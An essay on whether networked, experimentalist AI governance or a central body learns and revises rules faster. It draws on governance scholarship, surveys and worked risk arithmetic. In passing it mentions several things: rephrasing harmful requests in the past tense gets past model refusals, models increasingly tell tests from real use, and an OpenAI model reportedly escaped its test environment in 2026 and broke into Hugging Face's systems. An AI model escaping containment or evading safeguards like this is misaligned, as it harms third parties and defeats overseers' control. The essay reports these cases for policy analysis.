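# Whether networked or centralized AI regimes learn and revise their rules faster

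## What it means for an AI regime to learn, and why speed matters

Many institutions shape the international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). National parliaments and the European Union pass laws, United Nations agencies and standards organisations draft principles and technical norms, government institutes test new models, and the companies that build them publish their own commitments. No single body has authority over all of these institutions. Some scholars think one should, because only a central body could turn a lesson into a common rule in time. Others, in a tradition called experimentalist governance, expect many linked bodies to learn faster by trying different rules and comparing the results.

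Political scientists use the word regime for the rules, norms and decision procedures that govern one issue among states and other actors. In a centralized regime, one body has authority to set common rules for the issue. In a networked regime, also called polycentric, several linked bodies deal with the issue and none ranks above the others. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the word fragmentation for a patchwork of organisations that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Such organisations may never exchange information, and without that exchange they have little of a network's capacity to learn.

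Real regimes lie on a spectrum between fully networked and fully centralized. Cihon and colleagues point out that world trade is highly, though not entirely, centralized under the World Trade Organization, while environmental treaties are far more scattered. A regime could also combine features of both types. For example, a central body could let its members run local trials, or a network could agree on a common deadline.

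An AI regime learns when people in its member bodies find that a rule works badly or is missing, and the rules change because of what they found. Lobbying or a new government can also lead to a revision without anyone having learned anything. Speed is also of little use if the new rule is no better than the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

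### The revision cycle

A lesson passes through five stages before it changes what anyone does:

1. Detect a problem.
2. Compare remedies.
3. Decide on a rule.
4. Make the rule binding, so that those it addresses have a legal duty to follow it.
5. Secure compliance.

In one example of detection, several AI companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. There were several kinds to compare: developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train a model to refuse harmful requests, or vet the customers who get access. Refusals, at least, are known to fail. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simply rephrasing a harmful request, such as putting it in the past tense, got past them.

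Suppose officials then decide that every developer must test for this capability before release. They still have to make that decision binding. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law. Once the duty is binding, the last stage is for every developer to run the tests well, which has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A developer might follow the rule exactly and still miss the capability. Somebody then has to detect a new problem, and the cycle starts again.

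The stages can take very different amounts of time. Cihon and colleagues count three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and another eight to bring it into force, so measuring only the time to reach a decision would miss most of the delay.

### Three meanings of "faster"

A regime may be faster at discovery (the first two stages), at decision (the third), or at reaching universal compliance, which requires all five. Some simple arithmetic shows why these can come apart. Let several agencies look for the same flaw, and let agency *i* need *d*ᵢ months to find it and a remedy. If the agencies share their findings at once, all of them know after the shortest of these times, min(*d*ᵢ). Each agency then needs *c*ᵢ months to adopt the remedy and enforce it at home. Everyone complies only when the slowest has finished:

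time to universal compliance = min(*d*ᵢ) + max(*c*ᵢ)

Adding agencies can shorten the first term and lengthen the second.

In a hypothetical network, five agencies would need 3, 8, 10, 14 and 20 months to discover a remedy, and 6, 9, 12, 18 and 40 months to adopt and enforce it. The network has the remedy after 3 months, when the first agency finds it, and reaches universal compliance after 43, when the slowest agency finishes enforcing it. A central body that needs 10 months to find the remedy, 18 to decide and bind its members, and 6 to secure compliance finishes after 34. It is seven months slower than the network at discovery but nine months faster at universal compliance. If the slowest agency needed 25 months instead of 40 to adopt and enforce the remedy, the network would reach universal compliance after 28 months and be faster at both.

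The formula makes favorable assumptions about both regimes. It assumes that the agencies in the network share everything immediately and that their trials differ enough for the extra ones to be worth running. It also assumes that the central body reaches a decision at all. Still, it shows what the disagreement is about, since most of the outcome depends on the slowest agency.

How much the slowest government matters depends on the risk. If a rule protects the users of a chatbot in one country, the first government to adopt it benefits straight away, whatever its neighbours do. But a weakest-link risk stays high until the least careful actor complies. Help with biological weapons looks like such a risk, because careful rules in nine countries do little if anyone can use a model built in a tenth. Bengio and colleagues note that countries without strong international coordination find it harder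 to deal with harms that cross borders, or with firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules, but that strong coordination requires giving up some sovereignty and regulatory experimentation, and may take a long time to negotiate.

### The pace that rules have to match

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a reasoning test that gives one indication of how quickly AI changes. The test consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players are not told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by acting. Their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people playing the game for the first time. Human testers could solve every game, but frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, scored below 1% in March 2026.

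By the dates in ARC Prize's *Results*, the best score was 7.78% on 9 July, 30.16% on 24 July and 99.95% on 2 September. The September figure depends on the test setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. An adapted setup uses features from the model's developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long sessions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

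Solving grid puzzles does not need regulating, and ARC Prize warns that games with fixed mechanics and closed goals do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The scores are useful here because they show how fast models improved, from failing almost completely to a near-perfect score on one setup and well over half marks on the other in about half a year. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, although the test's designers had expected models to keep needing more actions than humans even after they could solve the games. The results also have a practical implication for regulators, because a testing requirement that set a pass mark but did not specify the setup would have produced two very different verdicts on the same model.

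Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, Bengio and colleagues write. Their example is the training-compute threshold, which some governance schemes use to decide which models carry extra duties based on the computing power used to train them. Developers have since made large gains through inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A model can therefore become more capable without any increase in the training compute that the rule measures.

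Rules can become outdated in this way under either type of regime, since a network of national laws can copy a bad threshold as easily as a central body can impose one. The comparison depends on who would notice the outdated rule first and who could then change it everywhere.

### What European experts expected

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in European AI policy about the same gap. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to map disagreement rather than build consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, and 29 different people took part in all.

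In the first round, 18 of 22 respondents (81%) thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. The other four were neutral. Only 28% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that treaties or international bodies would provide robust global governance by the end of the decade, while 37% thought it unlikely or very unlikely and 36% were neutral. Yet 86% called such governance desirable.

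Only five of the 22 panel members picked the pace of technology as one of the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, while ten picked the lack of global or intergovernmental bodies. In the second round, the panel rated several ways to keep EU rules up to date. Money and staff for enforcement came first, followed by amending the law through secondary acts, which do not require reopening the whole statute. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new technology under a regulator's supervision, came last. The panel therefore favored the later stages of the cycle and had least faith in the option closest to local experiment. It was also lukewarm about every forum for global cooperation. On a five-point scale of importance, a network of AI safety institutes averaged 3.37 and international agreements 3.58, a difference too small to be meaningful with 19 respondents. The UN system scored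 clearly lower, at 2.79.

A survey like this can show what people close to the process expect and where they think it stalls. It cannot measure how fast a regime revises its rules, and nobody asked the panel whether a network or a central body would do it faster. About one in seven of those invited took part, and hardly any came from industry, which Ojanen and colleagues say may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. The answers also predate the reasoning models of late 2024. One respondent rejected the premise that regulation lags behind innovation, calling it an old argument and "not universally true", because a law written in technology-neutral terms can cover inventions its drafters never saw. The objection is reasonable, since a broad enough rule needs less revision and its regime can be slower, although somebody still has to decide how the broad words apply to each new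 case.

### Evidence for each stage

Better evidence exists, but no single kind covers the whole cycle. Formal models and laboratory experiments on groups inform detection and comparison. They can show whether people who share results find good solutions sooner, but they provide very little evidence about whether a reluctant government would then adopt one. Field studies, which do take politics into account, together inform comparison and decision. Some examine peer review, in which the members of a regime compare and question one another's results, and others examine policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to others. The most useful evidence on turning a decision into a binding rule is the record of older treaty bodies, especially those that use tacit acceptance, a procedure by which a change binds every member that does not object by a deadline.

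AI regimes also have a short record of their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing institutes and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, provides evidence on detection and comparison. The AI laws that governments have passed, copied and amended provide evidence on decision and binding force. The compliance stage has the least evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how consistently developers follow current safety practices, or how much those practices reduce risk.

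## The experimentalist argument for learning through local trials

The theory of experimentalist governance provides the most fully developed argument for expecting linked bodies to learn faster than a central one. Scholars worked it out for fields such as water, energy and employment policy, years before governments had to think about frontier AI. They start by assuming that nobody knows which rule will work. A body that writes a single rule for everyone may well get it wrong, and it will have no other rule to compare it with. If several governments try different rules towards the same goal and question one another's results, they should notice errors sooner.

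### From American government to global regimes

Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel, two American law professors, set out the idea in a 1998 law review article, "A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism". They wanted local bodies to fit solutions to their own circumstances, and regional and national bodies to require local bodies to share what they learned with others facing similar problems. Morgan (2018), in *Experimental Governance and Territorial Development*, calls democratic experimentalism pragmatist, after the philosophical tradition that judges ideas by what happens when people act on them.

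Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, found a similar pattern in the European Union. Member states and EU institutions jointly set a broad goal, such as "good water status" or a unified energy grid, and agree how to measure progress. National ministries and regulators then pursue the goal as they see fit. In return, they regularly report their results and defend them before peers who tried other approaches. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures, and bring in newcomers whose views have come to seem indispensable.

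Sabel and Zeitlin traced this pattern through more than a dozen fields, from drug authorization to maritime safety. They define it by what the participants do, so a forum, a council of regulators or a networked agency can all qualify. This definition is broad and may make the pattern too easy to find, since many ordinary committees also set goals and exchange reports.

The EU has courts, a budget and a Commission that can propose laws. The world has nothing comparable, but Sabel and Zeitlin argue in *Experimentalist Governance* (2012) that the approach suits transnational problems particularly well. No sovereign has the authority to set common goals for the world, even in theory, and conditions vary so much that uniform rules are even harder to adopt and enforce than within one country. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel turned the European pattern into a general model in *Global Experimentalist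 Governance* (2014), with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as their main example. Sabel and Victor applied the same reasoning to climate policy in *Making the Paris Process More Effective* (2016) and at book length in *Fixing the Climate* (2022).

Experimentalists do not recommend the method for everything. According to Sabel and Victor, negotiating one comprehensive agreement makes sense when uncertainty is low and the parties know their own interests, as when the United States and the Soviet Union bargained directly over strategic weapons. Sabel and Victor expect more progress from experiments when governments do not know what is feasible or what it will cost them.

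### Five steps from a shared problem to a revised rule

De Búrca and colleagues describe an ideal type, a pure model that real regimes only approximate. They count a regime as experimentalist only if it has all five elements. They say little about speed, but each element suggests a reason learning might be faster.

The first step is a discussion among governments, firms and campaigners who broadly agree that they share a problem, though they need not agree on how large it is or how to solve it. The founders of the ozone regime, for instance, agreed that certain chemicals threatened the ozone layer, but not on the size of the risk or on whether industry could find substitutes. Starting here saves the time negotiators would otherwise spend waiting for firm evidence.

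Next, the participants agree on open-ended goals. They can usually agree that rivers should be cleaner sooner than they can agree on a limit for each pollutant, because nobody has to know yet what the goal will cost. Sabel and Victor explain that detailed bargaining can stall when governments cannot tell which commitments they will be able to keep, because the cautious ones prefer deadlock to a promise that may prove too expensive. A vague goal avoids this, although it may only postpone some of the disagreement.

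The third step leaves implementation to local actors, who have considerable freedom to adapt the common goals to their own conditions. Much of the gain in speed comes from working in parallel. If five possible remedies each take six months to try, one agency trying them in turn needs up to 30 months, while five agencies trying one each need six. A central body could also order five trials at once, so this advantage isn't unique to networks. But experimentalists also expect people with local knowledge to try remedies that no one at the center would have thought of.

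In the fourth step, the local actors report continuously on their work and submit the outcomes to peer review. In the previous section's hypothetical network, immediate sharing gave all five agencies the remedy after 3 months, whereas the average agency would have waited 11 months if they had worked in isolation. Reports of failure also save time, because other agencies can skip a remedy that has already failed elsewhere.

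Finally, the participants periodically re-evaluate their goals and practices and revise them in light of the reviews. In most legislatures, somebody who wants to change a law first has to win an argument about whether to reopen it. Scheduled revision removes that argument. It also makes early mistakes less serious, since the participants can correct them in the next round, as Sabel and Zeitlin point out in a later working paper.

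How much time the fifth step saves depends on the interval between reviews, which the ideal type does not fix. A lesson that turns up at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval for the next review. The parties to the ozone treaty reassess their control measures every four years, so the average wait there would be two years. At the pace of the ARC-AGI-3 results, AI models could make a whole leap in ability between one review and the next, even if reviews were annual.

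### What remains for the center to do

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also believed that local knowledge is indispensable. She studied communities that manage shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, but de Búrca and colleagues distinguish their model from hers. In her successful cases the center virtually disappears. The users bargain with one another tit for tat, and they never put much of what they know into words. That may work very well for one fishery, but the users of another along the coast have no way of learning what the first group knows.

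An experimentalist regime has a center, but its work differs from a legislature's. The center pools the information that local units send in, organizes the peer review, and occasionally invokes a penalty default. A small staff can be enough for this. De Búrca and colleagues cite a study that found only six to eight program officers in the ozone treaty's secretariat. The regime remains a network because the center has little or no authority to tell the members what to do.

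The members hold one another to account mainly by requiring each to explain to its peers why it chose its approach, and to justify its results by measures they all agreed on. In an ordinary hierarchy, a superior checks whether a subordinate followed the rule, which is of limited use if the superior does not know whether the rule is any good. If an agency departs from the common guidance and gets better results, its peers should treat this as a discovery, even though a strict compliance check would record it as a breach.

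Peers who have run trials of their own are also harder to fool than a distant superior. But de Búrca and colleagues warn that wider participation creates new opportunities to pursue hidden agendas, and that some participants may soften their criticism in return for access to decision makers.

### The penalty default

The theory relies on the penalty default to explain why a government with something to hide would take part. A penalty default is an outcome that no party wants and that somebody imposes if the parties fail to cooperate. De Búrca and colleagues say it typically works by taking away much of the parties' control over their own fate. Sabel and Victor describe it as a draconian sanction, such as exclusion from a valuable market, for those who persistently withhold information or refuse to use it in good faith.

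On that description, the penalty falls on actors who refuse to join the search, not on those whose trials fail. This matters for learning because an agency that expects punishment for a failed trial has a strong incentive to hide it.

The threat can come from sources other than a world authority. De Búrca and colleagues mention that the United States can use trade sanctions to block tuna caught in ways that violate its standards, and that a consumer boycott can have a similar effect. Sabel and Victor add that some firms cooperate because they fear damage to their brands.

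The threat of a penalty default is also the main element that can speed up the slowest member's part of the revision cycle. The other elements mostly shorten the time to discovery. In the hypothetical network, the slowest agency took 40 months for adoption and enforcement, and better reports and livelier reviews would have made little difference to that time unless the agency had a reason to act faster.

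### An AI example: testing models for dangerous cyber capability

Governments worry that frontier AI will help malicious actors create cyber-weapons. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), this worry has driven much of the demand for independent tests, and government AI safety institutes are the main bodies expected to run them. A hypothetical experimentalist regime for such tests shows what the five steps would require.

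The governments whose institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could start the discussion, together with developers, security firms and the operators of hospitals and power grids. They might agree that no developer should release a model that lets an unskilled person break into well-defended computer systems. This goal doesn't specify how unskilled the person is or what counts as well defended, and the participants would expect the trials to help them decide.

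Each institute would then choose its own test. One might ask the model to find a hidden file on a deliberately vulnerable machine. Another might build a copy of a company's network and count how many stages of an intrusion the model completes. A third might recruit novices, give half of them access to the model and compare how far each half gets. The governments could also try different rules. One could require a test before any release, while another could let developers release a model to vetted security teams first, so that those teams could repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

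All the institutes would report on agreed measures, such as the share of tasks the model completed, the cost of each attempt and the tools it had. They would have to describe the setup in detail, because it can change a model's score as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3. In the peer review, institutes would rerun one another's tests on the same model and ask why the results differed. If a model failed to find the hidden file but got a long way into the copied company network, the reviewers would learn that the simpler test misses something important.

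Secrecy would make peer review harder here than in water policy. A full account of a successful attack is itself dangerous, and developers guard the details of their models. If institutes shared their scores but withheld their methods, their peers would have little to question.

The participants would meet again after, say, six months to rewrite the tests, the pass mark and perhaps the goal. Their new standard would still bind nobody until governments put it into law or made it a condition for access to their markets. The penalty default could be a deliberately crude rule that participating governments agree on in advance. If a developer refused to share its test results, they would ban the sale of all its new models above a certain amount of training compute until outside testers had examined them. Regulators would dislike holding up harmless models along with dangerous ones, and developers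 would not want to lose customers.

Such a threat would work on a company that earns more from those markets than it gains from secrecy, but not on a group that offers its models as free downloads or a government that is content for its developers to sell elsewhere.

### Four conditions and an important concession

De Búrca and colleagues propose four conditions under which they expect experimentalist governance to thrive. They present these as hypotheses to encourage further research and do not claim to have a complete theory.

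1. Governments cannot write a comprehensive set of rules and monitor compliance with them effectively.
2. Governments do not disagree so strongly about basic principles that they get stuck.
3. Civil society actors, whether new or previously marginal, help to set the agenda or solve the problems.
4. Key actors are willing to cooperate, or somebody can threaten the reluctant ones with a penalty default.

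AI seems to meet the first condition easily. If legislators had known how models would develop, they would not have relied so heavily on training-compute thresholds, which inference-time scaling has since undermined. AI also seems able to meet the third, since academics and campaign groups already take part in many AI forums. The other two are more doubtful, because the United States and China are competing over AI and both have companies to protect.

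De Búrca and colleagues make their most important concession for AI when they discuss basic disagreement. They write that experimentalist governance is unlikely to thrive when distributive conflict (conflict over who gains and who loses) is substantial, penalty defaults are unavailable or ineffective, and unsatisfactory responses could have high and irreversible costs. They join these conditions with "and", so they don't claim that the model must fail wherever only one holds. A regime might cope with irreversible risks if its members had few conflicting interests, or with sharp conflict if it had a strong penalty default.

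Still, experimentalists tolerate errors because the next round can correct them, and some AI harms cannot be reversed. If one country's lax rule allowed somebody to build a biological weapon, other countries would learn from it, but revising the rule would not undo the harm. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded copies. Mistakes in many other AI rules are much easier to correct. A government that tries a poor labeling rule for AI-generated images can replace it a year later with little lasting damage, so the argument for local trials is far stronger for such rules.

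Defenders of experimentalism have a partial answer for the dangerous cases, which is that countries can try out different testing methods without trying out different release policies. Five institutes can try five ways of measuring whether a model helps with hacking, before release and inside secure facilities, and a bad test does no harm if a better one catches the problem in time. Local experiments could therefore improve detection even where it would be reckless to let each country experiment with what developers may release. But somebody would have to hold back the release in every country while the institutes compared their results, and the network may have no power to do that.

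It is unclear whether the five steps make a regime faster. De Búrca and colleagues say they do not seek to evaluate the successes or failures of experimentalist governance. They defend it as attractive in principle because it is participatory, informed by local knowledge and adaptive. In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin call the EU's innovations "surprisingly effective", but a regime can be effective without being faster than the alternative. The claim about speed is a plausible hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing experimentalist regimes with centralized ones that deal with similar problems.

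### Objections about hierarchy, motives and power

In 2010 Sabel and Zeitlin published an edited volume on experimentalist governance in the EU. Two years later, political scientists and legal scholars discussed it in a symposium, which Eckert and Börzel (2012) introduced in *Experimentalist governance*. One of the critics, the political scientist Tanja Börzel (2012), asked in *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?* how far the concept differs from existing ones, how common the practice is compared with the alternatives, and how it affects policy.

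In her earlier *European Governance* (2007), Börzel argued that the EU runs largely on negotiated agreements, made in what political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, and that it has hardly any networks that systematically involve private actors. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, define this shadow as legislative and executive decisions, and ask whether newer, softer forms of governance can solve problems without it.

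The objection is serious for anyone using European evidence in a debate about global AI rules. If European regulators share their results and revise their rules mainly because the Commission might otherwise push through a law, then their speed is partly due to a central authority, and a global network without such an authority would probably be slower.

Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, considered the concept useful for describing policymaking in complex and diverse political systems. He also examined its assumptions about why individual actors behave as they do, which are a weak spot. De Búrca and colleagues later wrote that experimentalist institutions reflect an awareness of the limits of foresight more than a concern with distribution. Some governments will fit that description, but others may join to protect a national company or delay a stricter rule, and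 they would choose convenient trials and report them selectively. Fossum also argued that properly assessing what experimentalism contributes to democracy requires paying more attention to elected representation.

Sabel and Zeitlin replied in the same symposium. They had already denied, in *Learning from Difference*, that experimentalist governance is rule-making in the shadow of hierarchy. A penalty default differs from a threat to legislate in what officials need to know. Officials who threaten to legislate need some idea of what law would work, and under deep uncertainty they have no better idea than the people they are threatening. To use a penalty default, they don't need to know the solution, only an outcome bad enough that everybody would rather cooperate.

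Sabel and Zeitlin's answer on motives and power rests on the circumstances in which they expect experimentalism to arise. In these settings, actors can work out an effective solution only while pursuing it, and none is strong enough to impose its preference without considering the others. Self-interested actors then have a reason to share information, since they are unsure what they should want and could not get it alone anyway.

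A penalty default differs from the shadow of hierarchy, but the difference does not fully answer the objection, because someone still needs enough power to impose the penalty, even if that power belongs to a large market rather than a world government. The answer on motives also depends on the uncertainty lasting. Once the trials have shown which rule works, they have usually also shown who will bear the burden, and a government that searched willingly may resist the result. An experimentalist regime could therefore find a rule that works quickly but be slow to adopt it.

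### The same reasoning in AI policy

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI, some without using the experimentalist label. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), compare today's legislators with the authorities of the early railway age, who feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour but neglected exploding boilers. They argue that governments should act rather than wait until they understand AI better, because doing nothing also shapes what happens. They also argue that governments should treat later changes to the rules as a normal part of regulating, not an embarrassment.

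Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that this is difficult. Regulations are often hard to agree on and institutions tend to prefer stability, so rules persist even when new evidence suggests they should change. This suggests an argument against harmonizing AI rules too early. The more governments have to agree on a rule, the harder it is to revise, and a mistaken rule would apply everywhere, with no alternative to compare it with. But they do not compare networks with central bodies, and the problem they describe also affects a single national parliament. A central body with a scheduled revision might well correct its rules sooner than a dozen parliaments without one.

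Many AI frameworks already include a promise to adapt. For example, the American standards agency NIST calls its AI risk framework a "living document" and promises to review it regularly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that such promises do not specify what kind of information should lead to a change. On balance, it defends this openness, because regulators can then respond to evidence that nobody foresaw. But they can also ignore evidence without breaking any promise. Peer review would help, because colleagues from other countries could ask an agency why it had not changed its rule.

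The most direct claim about speed comes from two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI. They propose a "network of networks", modeled on the internet, in which governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers work through many overlapping forums. If one forum stalls, work continues in another. They expect some duplication and welcome it as a source of natural experiments. They warn that a larger or more centralized structure risks delay from bureaucracy and geopolitical tension.

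Experimentalists also appeal to Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of connection points. Five bodies can form 10 pairs and ten bodies can form 45, so information has many more routes to spread, which is a reason to expect faster discovery. But the law doesn't cover how soon the bodies act on what they hear, and coordinating across 45 pairs of regulators might also take a great deal of time.

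As evidence, Kerry and colleagues cite a six-month burst of activity after the release of ChatGPT, which produced the G7's Hiroshima Process and code of conduct, voluntary commitments to the White House, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The response took about eleven months, from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the Bletchley summit at the start of November 2023, which is still quick by diplomatic standards. But none of these documents was binding, so the episode shows that a network can reach the decision stage quickly when nobody is obliged to act on the decision.

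The proposal also lacks much of what makes experimentalism a method of learning. Its natural experiments have no agreed measure of success, and participants have no duty to explain their results to one another and face no penalty for refusing. Sabel and Victor had the same worry about climate policy, that decentralization without good information could turn into "chaos and inaction that masquerades as real policy". Kerry and colleagues themselves recognize that divergent rules let companies play one jurisdiction off against another, and they want governments to make their rules interoperable. Meta and Microsoft fund both think tanks, which state that their donors do not influence the findings.

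Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explicitly applies experimentalist governance to AI. Many expected the EU's AI Act to become a global standard through the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European rules because the European market is so large. Crum doubts this will happen, because AI involves more uncertainty than earlier digital technologies did and because companies can fairly easily adapt many AI products to each market instead of following European rules everywhere. He expects regulators to watch one another and copy selectively.

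Crum also finds experimentalist features inside the Act. It sets procedures more often than precise standards, and leaves much of the detail to standards organizations and to codes of practice that companies, experts and civil society groups help to write. It also divides enforcement between national authorities, which supervise most high-risk applications, such as systems used in hiring or policing, and the Commission's AI Office, which has almost exclusive charge of general-purpose models. Crum suggests that one of these strategies may eventually dominate the other. That would be an interesting but imperfect test of local against central supervision, because the two sets of officials regulate different things.

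Crum's article is a forecast, written before much of the Act took effect, and his version of experimentalism is looser than that of de Búrca and colleagues. Regulators who read about each other's laws and borrow what they like are learning, but they have not agreed to report on common measures or to answer for their results. Agreement on goals is also weak. Crum cites the statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as a sign of consensus, but notes that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

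Crum accepts that countries in different circumstances may never converge on the same rules. That may be sensible for hiring software, since labor law also differs by country. But lasting differences in the rules for models that can help someone attack a power grid would leave the weakest rules in force somewhere, however much other regulators had learned.

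## The argument that only a central body can act on lessons in time

Supporters of a central AI body can accept most of the experimentalist account of discovery. They may agree that five agencies will find a flaw sooner than one, and still object that the finding is of little use while the developers who cause the danger are free to ignore it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A lesson protects nobody until it binds the people who create the risk.
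2. Frontier AI carries weakest-link risks, so partial compliance leaves most of the danger in place.
3. When adoption is voluntary, the actors with the most to lose from a rule adopt it last, if at all.
4. A body with authority over all of them can set one date by which everyone must comply.

If all four premises hold, a central body shortens the stages that determine when people are safe, so it can protect them sooner even if it is slower at discovery, as it was in the earlier hypothetical comparison. But each premise describes some AI risks well and others badly.

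### When a lesson needs a binding rule

Potential victims can use some lessons to protect themselves without any rule. If an institute finds that a new model is good at exploiting a flaw in hospital software, the hospitals can fix the flaw that week. Developers also sometimes act before the law requires it, as they did in 2025 when they added safeguards to stop their models from helping with biological weapons.

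A binding rule matters more when the company that has to change its behavior is not the one that would be harmed. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of other platforms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) describes the incident as the first of a growing number of similar disclosures. Hugging Face could repair its own defenses afterwards, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

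Even then, the rule need not be international. A government that finds hiring software rejecting older applicants can fine the employers and vendors operating in its territory. Involving a central body would add little and make the negotiation longer.

### Risks that depend on the least careful developer

Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one careless developer. Accidents work differently, because nobody chooses where they happen.

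Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance per year of letting a dangerous model escape, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one escape per year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If nine of the developers adopt a containment method that cuts their own risk to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 9%. If the tenth adopts it too, the chance falls to about 5%. A voluntary network that persuaded nine developers would therefore achieve most of the reduction in risk that a universal rule could.

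The result changes if the holdout is also the most reckless developer. If the tenth developer has a 30% chance of an escape, reform by the other nine lowers the total chance of an escape only from 56% to 33%. Nobody has a full record of containment failures, so it is hard to say which example is closer to the real industry.

| Risk | Whose compliance protects people | What a central body would add |
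|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that rejects older applicants | Employers and vendors in one country | Very little |
| Fraud from abroad with cloned voices | Developers and phone companies in several countries | Some help with enforcement across borders |
| Models that escape during tests | Each developer that tests such models | Most, if the holdouts are the most reckless |
| Downloadable models that help make biological weapons | Every developer able to build one | A great deal, if its rules reach the holdouts |

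The argument for binding everyone is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse of models that anyone can obtain, and weakest for harms that stay inside one legal system. Many of the AI rules legislators work on, such as those for hiring or policing, address harms of the second kind.

### Volunteers, holdouts and the source of authority

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control over AI, supports the premise about volunteers. It concludes that self-governance by frontier companies is falling short where it matters most, because of competitive pressure that no governance framework yet restrains. A developer that holds back a model for three months of tests may lose customers to one that does not. *Position* (2026), which proposes a common technical format for describing AI risks, adds that fragmented rules will keep encouraging regulatory arbitrage, in which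 firms exploit differences between jurisdictions, until there is a shared baseline.

Competition can also make companies want a common rule, since a delay harms a developer much less if its rivals have to accept the same delay. That may be one reason Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face went to the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

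The argument's last premise is its weakest, because a body that can bind every government has to get its authority from every government. Governments that would resist a rule have much the same reasons to resist a body that could impose it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, notes that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week as the Security Council briefing. Without the United States, a central body could bind a hundred governments and still have no direct authority over the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

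It could still reach those companies through its members' markets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This resembles the experimentalists' penalty default, and governments could impose it without a central body. But they would all have to act at about the same time, or each would worry that its own users would lose access to the best models. Coordinating the date is one thing a central body might do well.

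### Trial and error under catastrophic risk

One could go further and argue that catastrophic risk rules out learning by trial and error altogether. Parallel trials save time but increase the total risk. If five countries each try a different release rule, and each rule carries a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%. A disaster could also harm people outside the country that ran the trial.

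This is a good reason not to experiment with releasing the most dangerous models, as experimentalists concede. But they argue that countries can still test a model in different ways while all of them withhold it.

The break-in at Hugging Face complicates that defense because it happened during a test. To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, testers have to let it try. If they contain it badly, the test becomes a trial of the dangerous activity itself, and outsiders suffer the harm.

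So it is better to distinguish trials whose failures stay inside the laboratory from trials whose failures can get out. Institutes can safely disagree about which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and how to score the results, but it isn't safe for each to learn by experience how much internet access a model should have while it tries to hack something. A common rule on containment would have to come first, and it would make the other experiments safer. This supports binding central authority over containment, but not over AI as a whole.

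A uniform global rule is also an experiment. If a central body sets the pass mark for a cyber test too low, every country's test will be too lenient. Catastrophic risk is a reason to set a strict common minimum, but not a reason for governments to forbid one another to exceed it.

### Expertise, incident reports and forum shopping

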